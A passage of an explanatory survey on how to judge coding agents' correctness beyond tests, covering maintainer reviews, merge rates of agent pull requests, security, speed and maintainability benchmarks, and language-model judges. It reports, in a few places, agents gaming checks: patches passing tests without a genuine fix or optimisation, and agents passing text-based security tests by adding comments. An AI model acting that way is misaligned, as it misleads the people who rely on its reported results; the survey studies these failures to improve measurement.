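Maintainers gave one main reason for rejecting each patch that had passed the tests: it did not fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or it worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without properly fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Claude models.

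METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on the 31 failing patches, which came from 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one issue. The sample was small and not random, and Aggarwal and Hu later estimated a much higher rate of wrongful rejection on the same benchmark.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

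The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 0.34/0.68 = 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. These two gaps are enough to calculate the approximate average scores.

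| | Share of all tasks | Share of patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% | 39% |
| Accepted by maintainers, adjusted | 33% | 58% |

METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, which lies between the unadjusted 61% and the adjusted 42%.

The adjustment uses the correction for grading errors from the section on wrongful rejections, with r = 0.32 and a = 0. It assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good agent patches as often as good human ones, and never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, a score of 34% would correspond to a true rate of 41% rather than 50%.

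The 68% acceptance rate for human patches is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between 16 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But the gap would disappear only if the true rate were as low as 39%, so there is little doubt that a gap exists.

The rejections of human patches may not all have been noise. A project's standards may have risen since it merged the patches, or the first reviewer may have been too lenient. On average the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, so their objections were mostly small. METR therefore tried a lower pass mark, counting any patch rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches passed, but the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so objections to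 small details can't explain most of the gap.

### Is the gap growing?

Between the oldest model and the newest, test scores rose faster than maintainers' scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. If that continued, benchmarks would overstate progress as well as the current level of performance. But the standard error is 5.5 points, and the estimate depends heavily on which data METR includes. If only models that led the field at release are included, which leaves out GPT-5, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, maintainers' scores rose faster than test scores.

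The gap also varies, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so it's impossible to say whether pytest's standards are higher or METR happened to recruit a strict reviewer.

METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by maintainers. These figures are rough because few SWE-bench tasks take a human very long, so METR had to extrapolate.

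METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback from reviewers, whereas the human patches were finished versions that had been through review. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

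### Larger tasks and newer models

An earlier METR review, *Research Update* (2025), found worse results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis, and passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged without changes.

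All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one didn't implement the main function correctly. The reviewers guessed that fixing them would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original developers needed for a whole task.

Zero out of four is weak evidence. If half of such patches were mergeable, all four would still be unmergeable one time in sixteen. The standard was also higher than in the later study, where the maintainers ignored missing tests. The tasks were much bigger too, with human patches averaging over 500 lines, compared with 17 in the later study. A larger patch presumably gives a reviewer more to object to.

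The closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. For *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and specified in advance what would make them reject a patch. A patch that breaks any of these rules scores zero. Otherwise, its score also depends on less important criteria such as readability. Tests check some of the criteria and language models check others, so no maintainer reads the patches.

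The best model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the new tasks, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. A patch that satisfies every blocking rule can still lose points, so the share of acceptable patches must be at least as high as these scores.

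These numbers can't be compared with METR's to measure progress, because the tasks and the standard both differ. They do suggest that getting work accepted is still much harder than passing tests, at least on tasks that maintainers chose for their difficulty. One maintainer's experience suggests that AI has improved on everyday work. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that 80% of the pull requests to his terminal library now involve AI. He writes that within a year, AI fixes went from plainly wrong to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark".

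A patch can work correctly and still fall short of a maintainer's standard, as in one FrontierCode task. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings to standard error, and use it for every warning in the program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text as with the approved version, but the patch breaks a blocking rule and scores zero. Cognition's reason is that if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, the warnings would be split between two places.

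The instructions didn't mention long warnings. An experienced developer might consider the rule obvious or might never have thought about it. A score of zero doesn't show whether the agent ignored a requirement or failed to guess a preference.

### Telling the agent what the reviewer wants

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned maintainers' review comments into requirements that a test can check, then ran the same agents on the same tasks with and without telling them the requirement.

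They began with merged pull requests from established Python projects and had a language model extract the changes that reviewers had explicitly asked for. They dropped requests about naming, formatting and documentation, along with anything too vague to test. An agent then looked for a place in another project where the same requirement would make sense, and planted a bug there. Each of the resulting 303 tasks has one set of tests for the bug and another for the requirement.

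In one task, a data library silently accepts a type of data that it can't export, and the agent has to make it raise an error. The reviewer also requires the error message to name the unsupported type. A patch that raises an error with only the message "unsupported data" fixes the bug but doesn't meet this requirement.

Each task comes with two reference patches. One passes the tests for the bug but fails the tests for the requirement, which shows that a patch can fix the bug without meeting the requirement. The other passes both sets of tests, so it is possible to do both.

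When He and colleagues told the agents the requirement, 644 of the agents' patches fixed the bug, but 221 of those (34%) violated the requirement. When the agents weren't told, about half of the patches that fixed the bug violated the requirement.

| Model | Bug fixed, not told | Bug fixed, told | Fixes that broke the requirement, not told | Fixes that broke the requirement, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
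| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 74.9% | 45.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% | 61.7% | 49.3% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% | 66.7% | 45.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 9.2% | 79.2% | 53.6% |

The last column shows that models still violated the requirement after being told about it. For GPT-5.5, stating the requirement removed only about a third of the violations. Reviewers' unwritten wishes therefore seem to explain only part of the gap between passing tests and being acceptable. Every model also fixed fewer bugs when the requirement was stated, possibly because it had one more thing to satisfy. He and colleagues ran each model only once per task in each condition, so the smaller differences could be chance.

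The 34% is not a reliable estimate of how often agents disregard reviewers, for two reasons. First, He and colleagues kept a requirement only if a natural fix for the bug would violate it, so every task includes a requirement that is easy to violate. Second, a test may demand more than the written requirement does, which audits found to be common in other benchmarks. He and colleagues screened for such mismatches with a language model and then by hand, but don't report how many were left.

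SWE-Gate also leaves out much of what maintainers object to, because it includes only requirements that a test can check. And it takes each requirement from a different project, so nobody knows whether the maintainers of the project in the task would insist on it.

### What happens to real pull requests

Agents now send many pull requests to public projects, where maintainers actually accept or refuse them. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares 31,268 closed pull requests from agents with 6,135 from people. Projects had merged 76.8% of the agents' pull requests and 82.8% of the people's. This gap is much smaller than METR's results might suggest, but the agents and the people weren't doing the same tasks or sending them to the same projects.

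The choice of project can reverse the result. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looks at pull requests that change the files used to set up servers and networks.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Difference from humans (points) | Difference within the same project (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 199,343 | 78.9% | – | – |
| Agent, not disclosed | 27,842 | 87.4% | +8.5 | −4.0 |
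| Agent, disclosed | 10,779 | 76.3% | −2.6 | −10.4 |

The last column also adjusts for the size of the change, the tool and the month. Undisclosed agents have the highest merge rate overall but a lower one than humans within the same project. This can happen if they mostly work on projects that merge nearly everything. Suppose one project merges 95% of human pull requests and 91% of agents', and another merges 50% of humans' and 46% of agents'. If agents send 90% of their pull requests to the first project and humans split theirs evenly, the agents' overall merge rate is 86.5% and the humans' is 72.5%.

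Projects were less willing to merge agents' work when the agents' involvement was disclosed. This could be prejudice, but people who disclose may also submit different kinds of work.

Even within one project, whether a pull request is merged may depend more on who has permission to merge than on the patch. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares about 1,000 agent pull requests with a similar number of human ones under the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones, and about 95% of the approved pull requests in each group were merged. But projects also merged 61% of the human pull requests that nobody else had approved, usually because the author merged them, compared with only 12% of the unapproved agent ones. These figures imply overall merge rates of about 41% for agents and 80% for humans, a gap twice as large as the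 gap in approval.

At the data company Airbyte, reviewers approved 72 of 169 agent pull requests (43%) and 17 of 162 human ones (10%), but the project merged 42% of the agents' pull requests and 94% of the humans'. The approval rate favors the agents and the merge rate favors the humans. Probably neither is a reliable measure of whose code was more correct, since Airbyte's own developers may rarely ask for approval.

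A merge does not prove that a person examined the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests and found no sign in 79% of them that anyone had requested or made changes. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agent pull requests had a recorded review, but 58% of those had been reviewed only by other agents. About 30% of all the agent pull requests therefore had a recorded review by a person, although maintainers can read code without leaving a comment.

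Refusals are just as hard to interpret. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) modelled the outcomes of 40,214 pull requests using 64 features and found that characteristics of the person or agent submitting mattered most. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI output. Maintainers usually closed them within three days and gave no reason. The reasons they did give ranged from a failed build to "looks AI to me".

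Maintainers have practical reasons for such shortcuts. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that open pull requests for DataFusion, a database query engine that Andrew Lamb helps maintain, rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and that one account opened 12 in under three hours. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb decided to concentrate on people who use the software, so a correct patch from a stranger may now go unread. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they didn't reject work simply because AI had written it. They wanted a limited change with a clear reason behind it, and they also wanted the contributor to answer questions and look after the code once it was merged.

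A revert rate, the share of merged patches that a project later undoes, is much harder to find than a merge rate, but it would add information that the reviewer didn't have. It would still miss mistakes that nobody noticed, and it would count working features that a project dropped because its plans changed.

### Does accepted work arrive sooner?

If an agent's patches need a lot of repair before a maintainer would accept them, they may save little time. METR measured how AI affected developers' speed in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). The slowdown was surprising because the best models at the time could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified, but it is a little less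 surprising if maintainers would have sent back many of those solutions.

A second trial began in August 2025, and METR (2026) reported that tasks now took less time with AI. The reduction was 18% for ten developers from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For 47 new developers it was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long tasks took in either group.

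METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the developers who gained most from AI avoided the trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The trials are better evidence about correctness than merge rates in one respect, because the time they measure includes checking and fixing the agent's work. But time saved also depends on how easy the work is to check, so a patch with one obvious mistake may save more time than a correct patch that takes an hour to verify. Some developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI, so the two groups of tasks may not have been finished to the same standard.

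### Acceptance as the standard

There is a good case for treating the maintainer's decision as the real standard and tests as a poor substitute. On most projects, the maintainer decides what the program should do when a request leaves that open. Lamb still sees many AI patches that are "correct" but solve the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has, and no test derived from the request would catch that. METR's maintainers also found plain bugs in patches that had passed every test.

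One argument against using maintainers' acceptance to measure correctness is that maintainers refused 32% of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Acceptance can also depend on details that don't affect behavior, since `LOG_WARNING` would print the same warnings either way. In public projects, it also depends on who sent the patch and how busy the reviewer is. An agent could raise its acceptance rate by learning each project's habits without making its programs behave any better.

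Much of this disagreement goes away if reviewers give their reasons. When a maintainer rejects a patch because it doesn't fix the issue or breaks other code, that is better evidence that the patch is incorrect than most hidden tests provide. When the maintainer rejects it for style, perhaps because it will be hard to change later, the patch may still be correct. A single acceptance rate counts both kinds of rejection, so it is a reasonable estimate of how much work an agent leaves for the maintainer but a poor estimate of how often its code is wrong.

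The reasons reviewers give are also subject to noise, which METR's study can't measure because it split the scikit-learn patches between its two reviewers instead of giving both the same ones. The results therefore don't show how often two maintainers of the same project would agree that a patch has a bug, or whether they would agree less often about style.

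## Is working code correct if it is insecure, slow or hard to change?

An agent can write code that unpacks every ordinary zip archive properly but is still insecure. An attacker can make an archive that lists a file under a name such as `../../settings`, which points outside the folder where the files belong. If the code doesn't check for such names, it will write the file there and may overwrite something important. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to explain why functional tests miss security faults.

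A functional test runs a program on the kind of input a user would send and checks the output. It rarely includes the input an attacker would send, and unless it has a time limit, a program can pass whether it takes ten seconds or a tenth of a second. It also doesn't measure how hard the code will be to change later. Researchers measure security by attacking the program, speed by timing it against an expert's version, and ease of change by repeatedly asking the agent for more changes.

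### Attacking a program that works

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing the server side of web applications. It combines 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks, for 392 tasks. Each solution goes through functional tests and then attacks that security experts prepared for that application. In early 2025 the best model got 60% of the applications working, and no model got more than 35% both working and secure. In a small run reported in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), 26 of 28 applications worked and 17 were also secure.

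A successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but a program that withstands every attack in the test may still be vulnerable to others. The measured share of secure programs is therefore only an upper bound. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) generated new attacks for the same applications, and more than twice as many solutions were judged insecure as with the experts' attacks.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the SusVibes benchmark from 186 features in which a developer made a security mistake and later fixed it. They remove each feature and ask an agent to write it again from a description that doesn't mention the security risk. The developer's first version must pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the fixed version must pass both.

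One of these features is Django's `verify_password` function, which compares a typed password with the stored one. The comparison is deliberately slow. Some accounts have no usable password, and for these Django runs a dummy comparison so that the refusal takes the usual time. An agent's version refused these accounts immediately. The refusal was correct, but it came sooner than the refusal for a nonexistent username, so an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames are real.

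The first row below comes from Zhao and colleagues. The others come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which ran newer agents on a 200-task version of SusVibes. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits if those agents look insecure.

| Scaffold and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
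| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% | 27% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |

Wu and colleagues got similar results in October 2026 with their benchmark, LSCBench, which has 150 known vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. The agent has to write a function, a file or a large part of the project around each vulnerability. The six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, and code that was both working and secure on 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the second measure, which means that between 27% and 34% of its working solutions were secure.

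Wu and colleagues had to replace many of their original security tests, because those tests searched the source code for certain text and an agent could pass by adding the right comment. The new tests attack the running program. To check these tests, they pasted the fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the code still failed.

SusVibes consists entirely of features that a developer once got wrong, and LSCBench favours vulnerabilities with large fixes in large codebases, so these results don't show that three quarters of agents' code in general is insecure. BaxBench starts from common kinds of application, which may be why a larger share of its working solutions withstood the attacks.

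It may also be unfair to count some of the failures against the agent. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never guarded against weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy. If only managers may open the salary file, an agent asked to build a file viewer can't be expected to guess that rule. The malicious archive is different because hardly anyone would want an upload to overwrite the server's settings.

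When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of security weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 55.4%.

### Racing an expert

In an optimisation task, the program already works, and the agent has to make it produce the same outputs faster. The original version can therefore serve as the oracle, at least on the inputs tested.

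*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) collects 102 cases in which a developer made a real project much faster. The agent gets the codebase from before that change and a script that exercises the slow part. Under the prompt, which Epoch AI's *GSO* page reproduces, the agent must keep the program's behaviour the same and must not tune it for the script's particular inputs. The grader runs tests that check the outputs and time the program.

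For each test i, let sᵢ be the expert's running time divided by the agent's. The agent solves the task if every output is right and

n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ) ≥ 0.95.

On a single test, this means that if the expert's version takes 10 seconds, the agent's may take up to about 10.5. The left side is a harmonic mean, so one very high result can't make up for a poor one. If an agent's version is 1,000 times as fast as the expert's on one test and a tenth as fast on another, the geometric mean, which is more commonly used, is 10, but the harmonic mean is 0.2.

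In 2025 Claude 4 made correct changes on about 70% of the tasks but reached 95% of the expert's speed on fewer than 5%. Models have improved quickly since then. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%.

Matching outputs doesn't guarantee that the agent improved the program. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that 18% of attempts passed the correctness tests without a genuine optimisation. Many of these failed the speed requirement, and GSO now has a model check the rest. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, adds hidden correctness tests and audits the agent's trajectory for the same reason.

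A program's running time varies slightly from run to run, so *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) times the old and new versions of the code 20 times each and discards the outliers. It then cuts the old version's recorded times by 1%, 2%, 3% and so on, until the new version is no longer significantly faster. The score is the largest cut at which the new version was still significantly faster. Experts' patches averaged 10.85%, and the best agent in the study, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 2.26%.

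Even the experts' performance gains don't always appear on a different machine. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran each expert patch from GSO, SWE-Perf and a third benchmark, SWE-fficiency, three times on each of four types of cloud machine.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Expert's patch faster every time | Expert's patch met the benchmark's own rule every time |
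|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

SWE-Perf's timings were steadier than those of the other two, but its gains are tiny. By its own cautious measure, the median gain was 0.03%, while the results for a typical task varied by about 1.4 percentage points between runs. GSO's experts cut the running time by a median of 54%. GSO requires most tests to run at least 1.2 times as fast as before, so the 52 GSO patches that were always faster but sometimes failed this rule did improve speed, though not always by enough.

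Outside benchmarks, people may never measure whether a patch makes code faster. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study in which 45.7% of agents' pull requests meant to improve performance described a check of the result, compared with 63.6% of people's.

### Living with an earlier shortcut

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to write a program from scratch and then extend it several times. For each new request, the agent has only its own code, not the earlier conversation. The benchmark contains 36 problems with 196 requests in total.

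In one problem, the first request is for a tool that searches Python files for exact text or text patterns. The second adds support for JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches based on code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds support for Go, Rust and Java.

An agent can pass the first set of tests with a text search written specifically for Python. The third request needs a parser, a component that works out the code's structure, because text patterns can't reliably find where a function call ends if it contains other calls. The quickest solution is to keep the old search and add the parser beside it, with a separate branch for each language. That may also pass, but by the fifth request every new language needs changes in several places, and something breaks if the agent forgets one. The agent's design choice at the first request made this mistake likely. In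 one attempt at this problem, a single function had grown to 117 lines by the end, with branches for every kind of rule.

GPT-5.5 did best, but it passed every test on only 14.8% of the requests, and no agent solved a whole problem. Leaving out the tests carried over from earlier requests raises GPT-5.5's score to 28.1%, so nearly half of the versions that met the new request failed an old test. Some of those old tests may have been failing from the start. Counting only behaviour that the request states or shows in an example raises the score to 66.8%, but that gap reflects failures on unusual inputs and error handling more than failures caused by later changes.

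Orlanski and colleagues also score the code itself on erosion and verbosity. To compute erosion, they give each function a weight equal to the number of independent paths through it, which goes up with every `if` and every loop, times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight that lies in functions with more than 10 paths. For example, if a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines (weight 200) and ten functions that each have 4 paths and 16 lines (weight 16 each), its erosion is 200/360, or 56%. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded.

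Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human projects. The comparison is a bit unfair because the agents wrote small programs from scratch, while many of the human projects were large and long established.

The study's own experiment doesn't support the conclusion that eroded code causes the later failures. When GPT-5.5 was prompted to avoid sloppy code, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of requests on which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The drop amounts to only 11 requests, and the other two models changed less. Still, if erosion were the main obstacle, halving it should have helped. The erosion score may be a better measure of what human readers dislike than of what makes agents fail.

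A direct test would give the agent a clean version of the program before each request and compare its results with those it gets when working from its own code. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) comes closer to this. Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates on that benchmark fell from 80% to 38% when agents had to build on their own earlier work.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from human code instead. Each task combines an old version of a real project with the tests from a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of changes) newer. One agent looks at the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. The original benchmark had 100 tasks, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a published release with 226.

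After each round, the grader counts how many tests have been gained since the start, as a share of those the agent could gain. If the project has lost tests overall, the score is negative. The final score is a weighted average over the rounds,

(γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ),

where aᵢ is the score after round i. If γ is greater than 1, later rounds count for more. An agent that scores 0.6 in all three rounds and one that scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 tie at 0.6 when γ is 1. When γ is 2, the second agent gets 0.77.

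This gives a higher score to an agent that finishes well, but it doesn't show whether clean early code was the reason. The count is also net, so an agent that makes ten more tests pass and breaks five scores the same as one that makes five more pass and breaks none. Chen and colleagues therefore report breakages separately. Most of the 20 models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in fewer than half.

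### Part of correctness, or something else?

Some people argue that users rely on code being secure, fast and easy to change, whether or not they mention it. Someone who orders an online shop, for example, expects the customer list to be private without having to ask. Others argue that a program can do its job and still be slow or poorly written, and that calling it incorrect confuses two different complaints.

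The answer seems to differ for security, speed and ease of change. If a correct program is one that gives an acceptable output for every input it has to handle, then the malicious archive is an input that the functional tests didn't try, and the program that mishandles it is incorrect. The password function is incorrect only if the time taken counts as part of the output. Speed can affect correctness in the same way if somebody has set a limit. For example, a car's brake controller that responds two seconds late has failed. But GSO's tasks have no such limit, and a program that is slower than the expert's version still gives the right answers.

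Even the wider definition of correctness doesn't cover ease of change. Two programs can respond identically to every input, at the same speed, even though one is much harder to extend. Chen and colleagues treat maintainability as correctness over time, which is a reasonable way to measure it. But when the fifth request breaks something, the fifth version of the program is incorrect, and the first may still have been correct.

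Whether or not security, speed and ease of change count as part of correctness, a single score leaves out a lot. Separate scores aren't enough by themselves either. If 60% of solutions work and 60% withstand attack, the share that do both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A security score alone can also mislead, because a program that does nothing withstands every attack. Wu and colleagues therefore use the share of solutions that both work and withstand attack as their main result.

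The joint share is also misleading on its own. In the small BaxBench run, giving the model a set of security requirements raised the number of applications that worked and were secure only from 17 to 18. But the number that worked fell from 26 to 21, so the share of working applications that were secure rose from 65% to 86%. On SusVibes, GPT-5.5 has almost the same joint share in Codex (22.4%) as in Cursor (24.0%), a difference within the 2 to 3 points of uncertainty that Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* reports for each score. Yet it produced working code 22 points more often in Cursor, so a company whose security team checks every change would probably prefer Cursor despite the similar joint shares.

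SWE-fficiency's score can depend heavily on a few tasks. It is the harmonic mean, over all 498 tasks, of the agent's speed-up divided by the expert's, and it counts an incorrect patch as no speed-up. Suppose an agent matches the expert on every task but one, where its patch is wrong. If the expert made that program 1.5 times as fast, the agent's overall score is 0.999. If the expert made it 1,000 times as fast, the score is 0.33. In the SWE-fficiency results that the audit of the three speed benchmarks examined, each agent's ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. GPT-5 came second of eight on that leaderboard and seventh on GSO's.

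## Can a language model judge whether the work is correct?

An agent's version of `verify_password` passed the functional tests but refused some logins too quickly, which an experienced reviewer might have noticed. But benchmarks need thousands of judgments, and METR's four maintainers reviewed only 296 patches. Many benchmarks therefore use a language model as the reviewer.

A grader has to determine what the program should do and what the patch makes it do. A model that judges a patch by reading it has to work out both. If experts write a list of criteria for the model to apply, they have already decided most of what the program should do. If the model writes tests, running them shows what the program does on the inputs tested.

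### Reading the patch

Language models judge short programs well. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models from six companies decide whether short Python and Java programs met a written requirement. The models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the buggy ones. When they also had to explain the problem and fix it, they rejected 5.9% of the correct programs and accepted 0.8% of the buggy ones.

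Those rates depend on labeling the programs correctly. When scored by the method of the study Farrag was repeating, the same models seemed to reject 20.3% of correct programs when asked to explain and fix. But the code for one of that study's benchmarks defined its tests without running them, and many of the programs labeled correct were faulty, including some that the models had rejected.

Patches to real projects are much harder to judge. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) collected patches for the same 250 issues from 35 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all of which used the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. Three models saw each issue and patch and judged whether the patch resolved the issue. They couldn't run the code or see the tests. Li then compared their verdicts with the official test results.

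| Judge | Wrong patches accepted (median agent) | Lowest and highest agent | Right patches rejected (median agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

"Wrong" here means that the patch failed the official tests, which also reject some correct patches. To see how much this mattered, Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review 489 of the patches alongside the developers' fix and tests. GPT-5.5 classified 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted as correct. Adjusting for this lowers the judges' average false-acceptance rates by only two to four points. However, GPT-5.5 may share the judges' weaknesses, and no person has labelled these patches.

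The judges were also inconsistent. When Li resubmitted 100 of the patches with the same prompt, each judge gave the same verdict as before on 86 to 91 of them.

Li showed the judges the same patches with and without the agent's final message, to test whether a confident summary would sway them. On average, the message made almost no difference to how often they accepted wrong patches.

A judge that accepts many wrong patches can still help choose among several attempts, because it only has to rank them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model score each attempt from 1 to 20. An ordinary judge reports only its most likely score, which produced a tie in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. The paper's method instead averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose the model gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 15 and a 40%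 chance of a 16, and gives another a 90% chance of a 15 and a 10% chance of a 16. An ordinary judge would score both attempts 15, but averaging gives 15.4 for the first and 15.1 for the second.

With the finer scores, a successful attempt at a Terminal-Bench task ranked above a failed attempt at the same task 77.5% of the time, up from 73.1%. Guessing would get 50%. Combining three separate criteria, such as whether the attempt met the task's requirements, raised the figure to 78.3%. But the top-ranked attempt may still be wrong, for example if every attempt rounds prices incorrectly.

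### When agents improve and the judge stays the same

As with tests, a judge that made the same share of mistakes on every agent's work would still rank the agents correctly. Li found that the share varies a great deal between agents, and that the judges accepted a larger share of the wrong patches from better agents. For the same issue, they accepted wrong patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. Li later found the same pattern in eight submissions that used a different scaffold, OpenHands, though on the same 250 issues.

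A plausible reason is that better agents make fewer obvious mistakes. Suppose a judge catches 90% of obvious mistakes and 20% of subtle ones. If half of an agent's wrong patches contain an obvious mistake and the other half a subtle one, the judge accepts 45% of them. If a better agent makes only subtle mistakes, the same judge accepts 80% of its wrong patches. Li's data fit this explanation but can't confirm it.

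This matters most when a company uses a judge to decide whether a new version of its agent is better than the old one. Li chose 20 such pairs before seeing any verdicts. The official tests showed a clear improvement in nine pairs and were inconclusive in the other 11. Three judges were used for each pair, giving 60 comparisons. In eight of these, the judge's verdicts showed a clear improvement where the tests were inconclusive, and in three they did not show an improvement that the tests had found.

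One pair compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a later submission that used higher reasoning effort and a newer scaffold. The share of issues solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, but rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini and by 9.6 according to GPT-6 Sol. In six of the eight cases, the new version scored slightly higher on the tests, so some of the improvements the judges reported may be real. The judges were overconfident more than they were wrong about which version was better, and they ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order.

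If the judge's error rates are measured on the old version, using them in the formula from the section on wrongful rejections can give the wrong corrected score for the new version. An invented example shows how this can happen.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 60% | 65% |
| Right patches the judge accepts | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong patches the judge accepts | 50% | 70% |
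| Judge's score | 74% | 83% |
| Score corrected with the old version's error rates | 60% | 82.5% |

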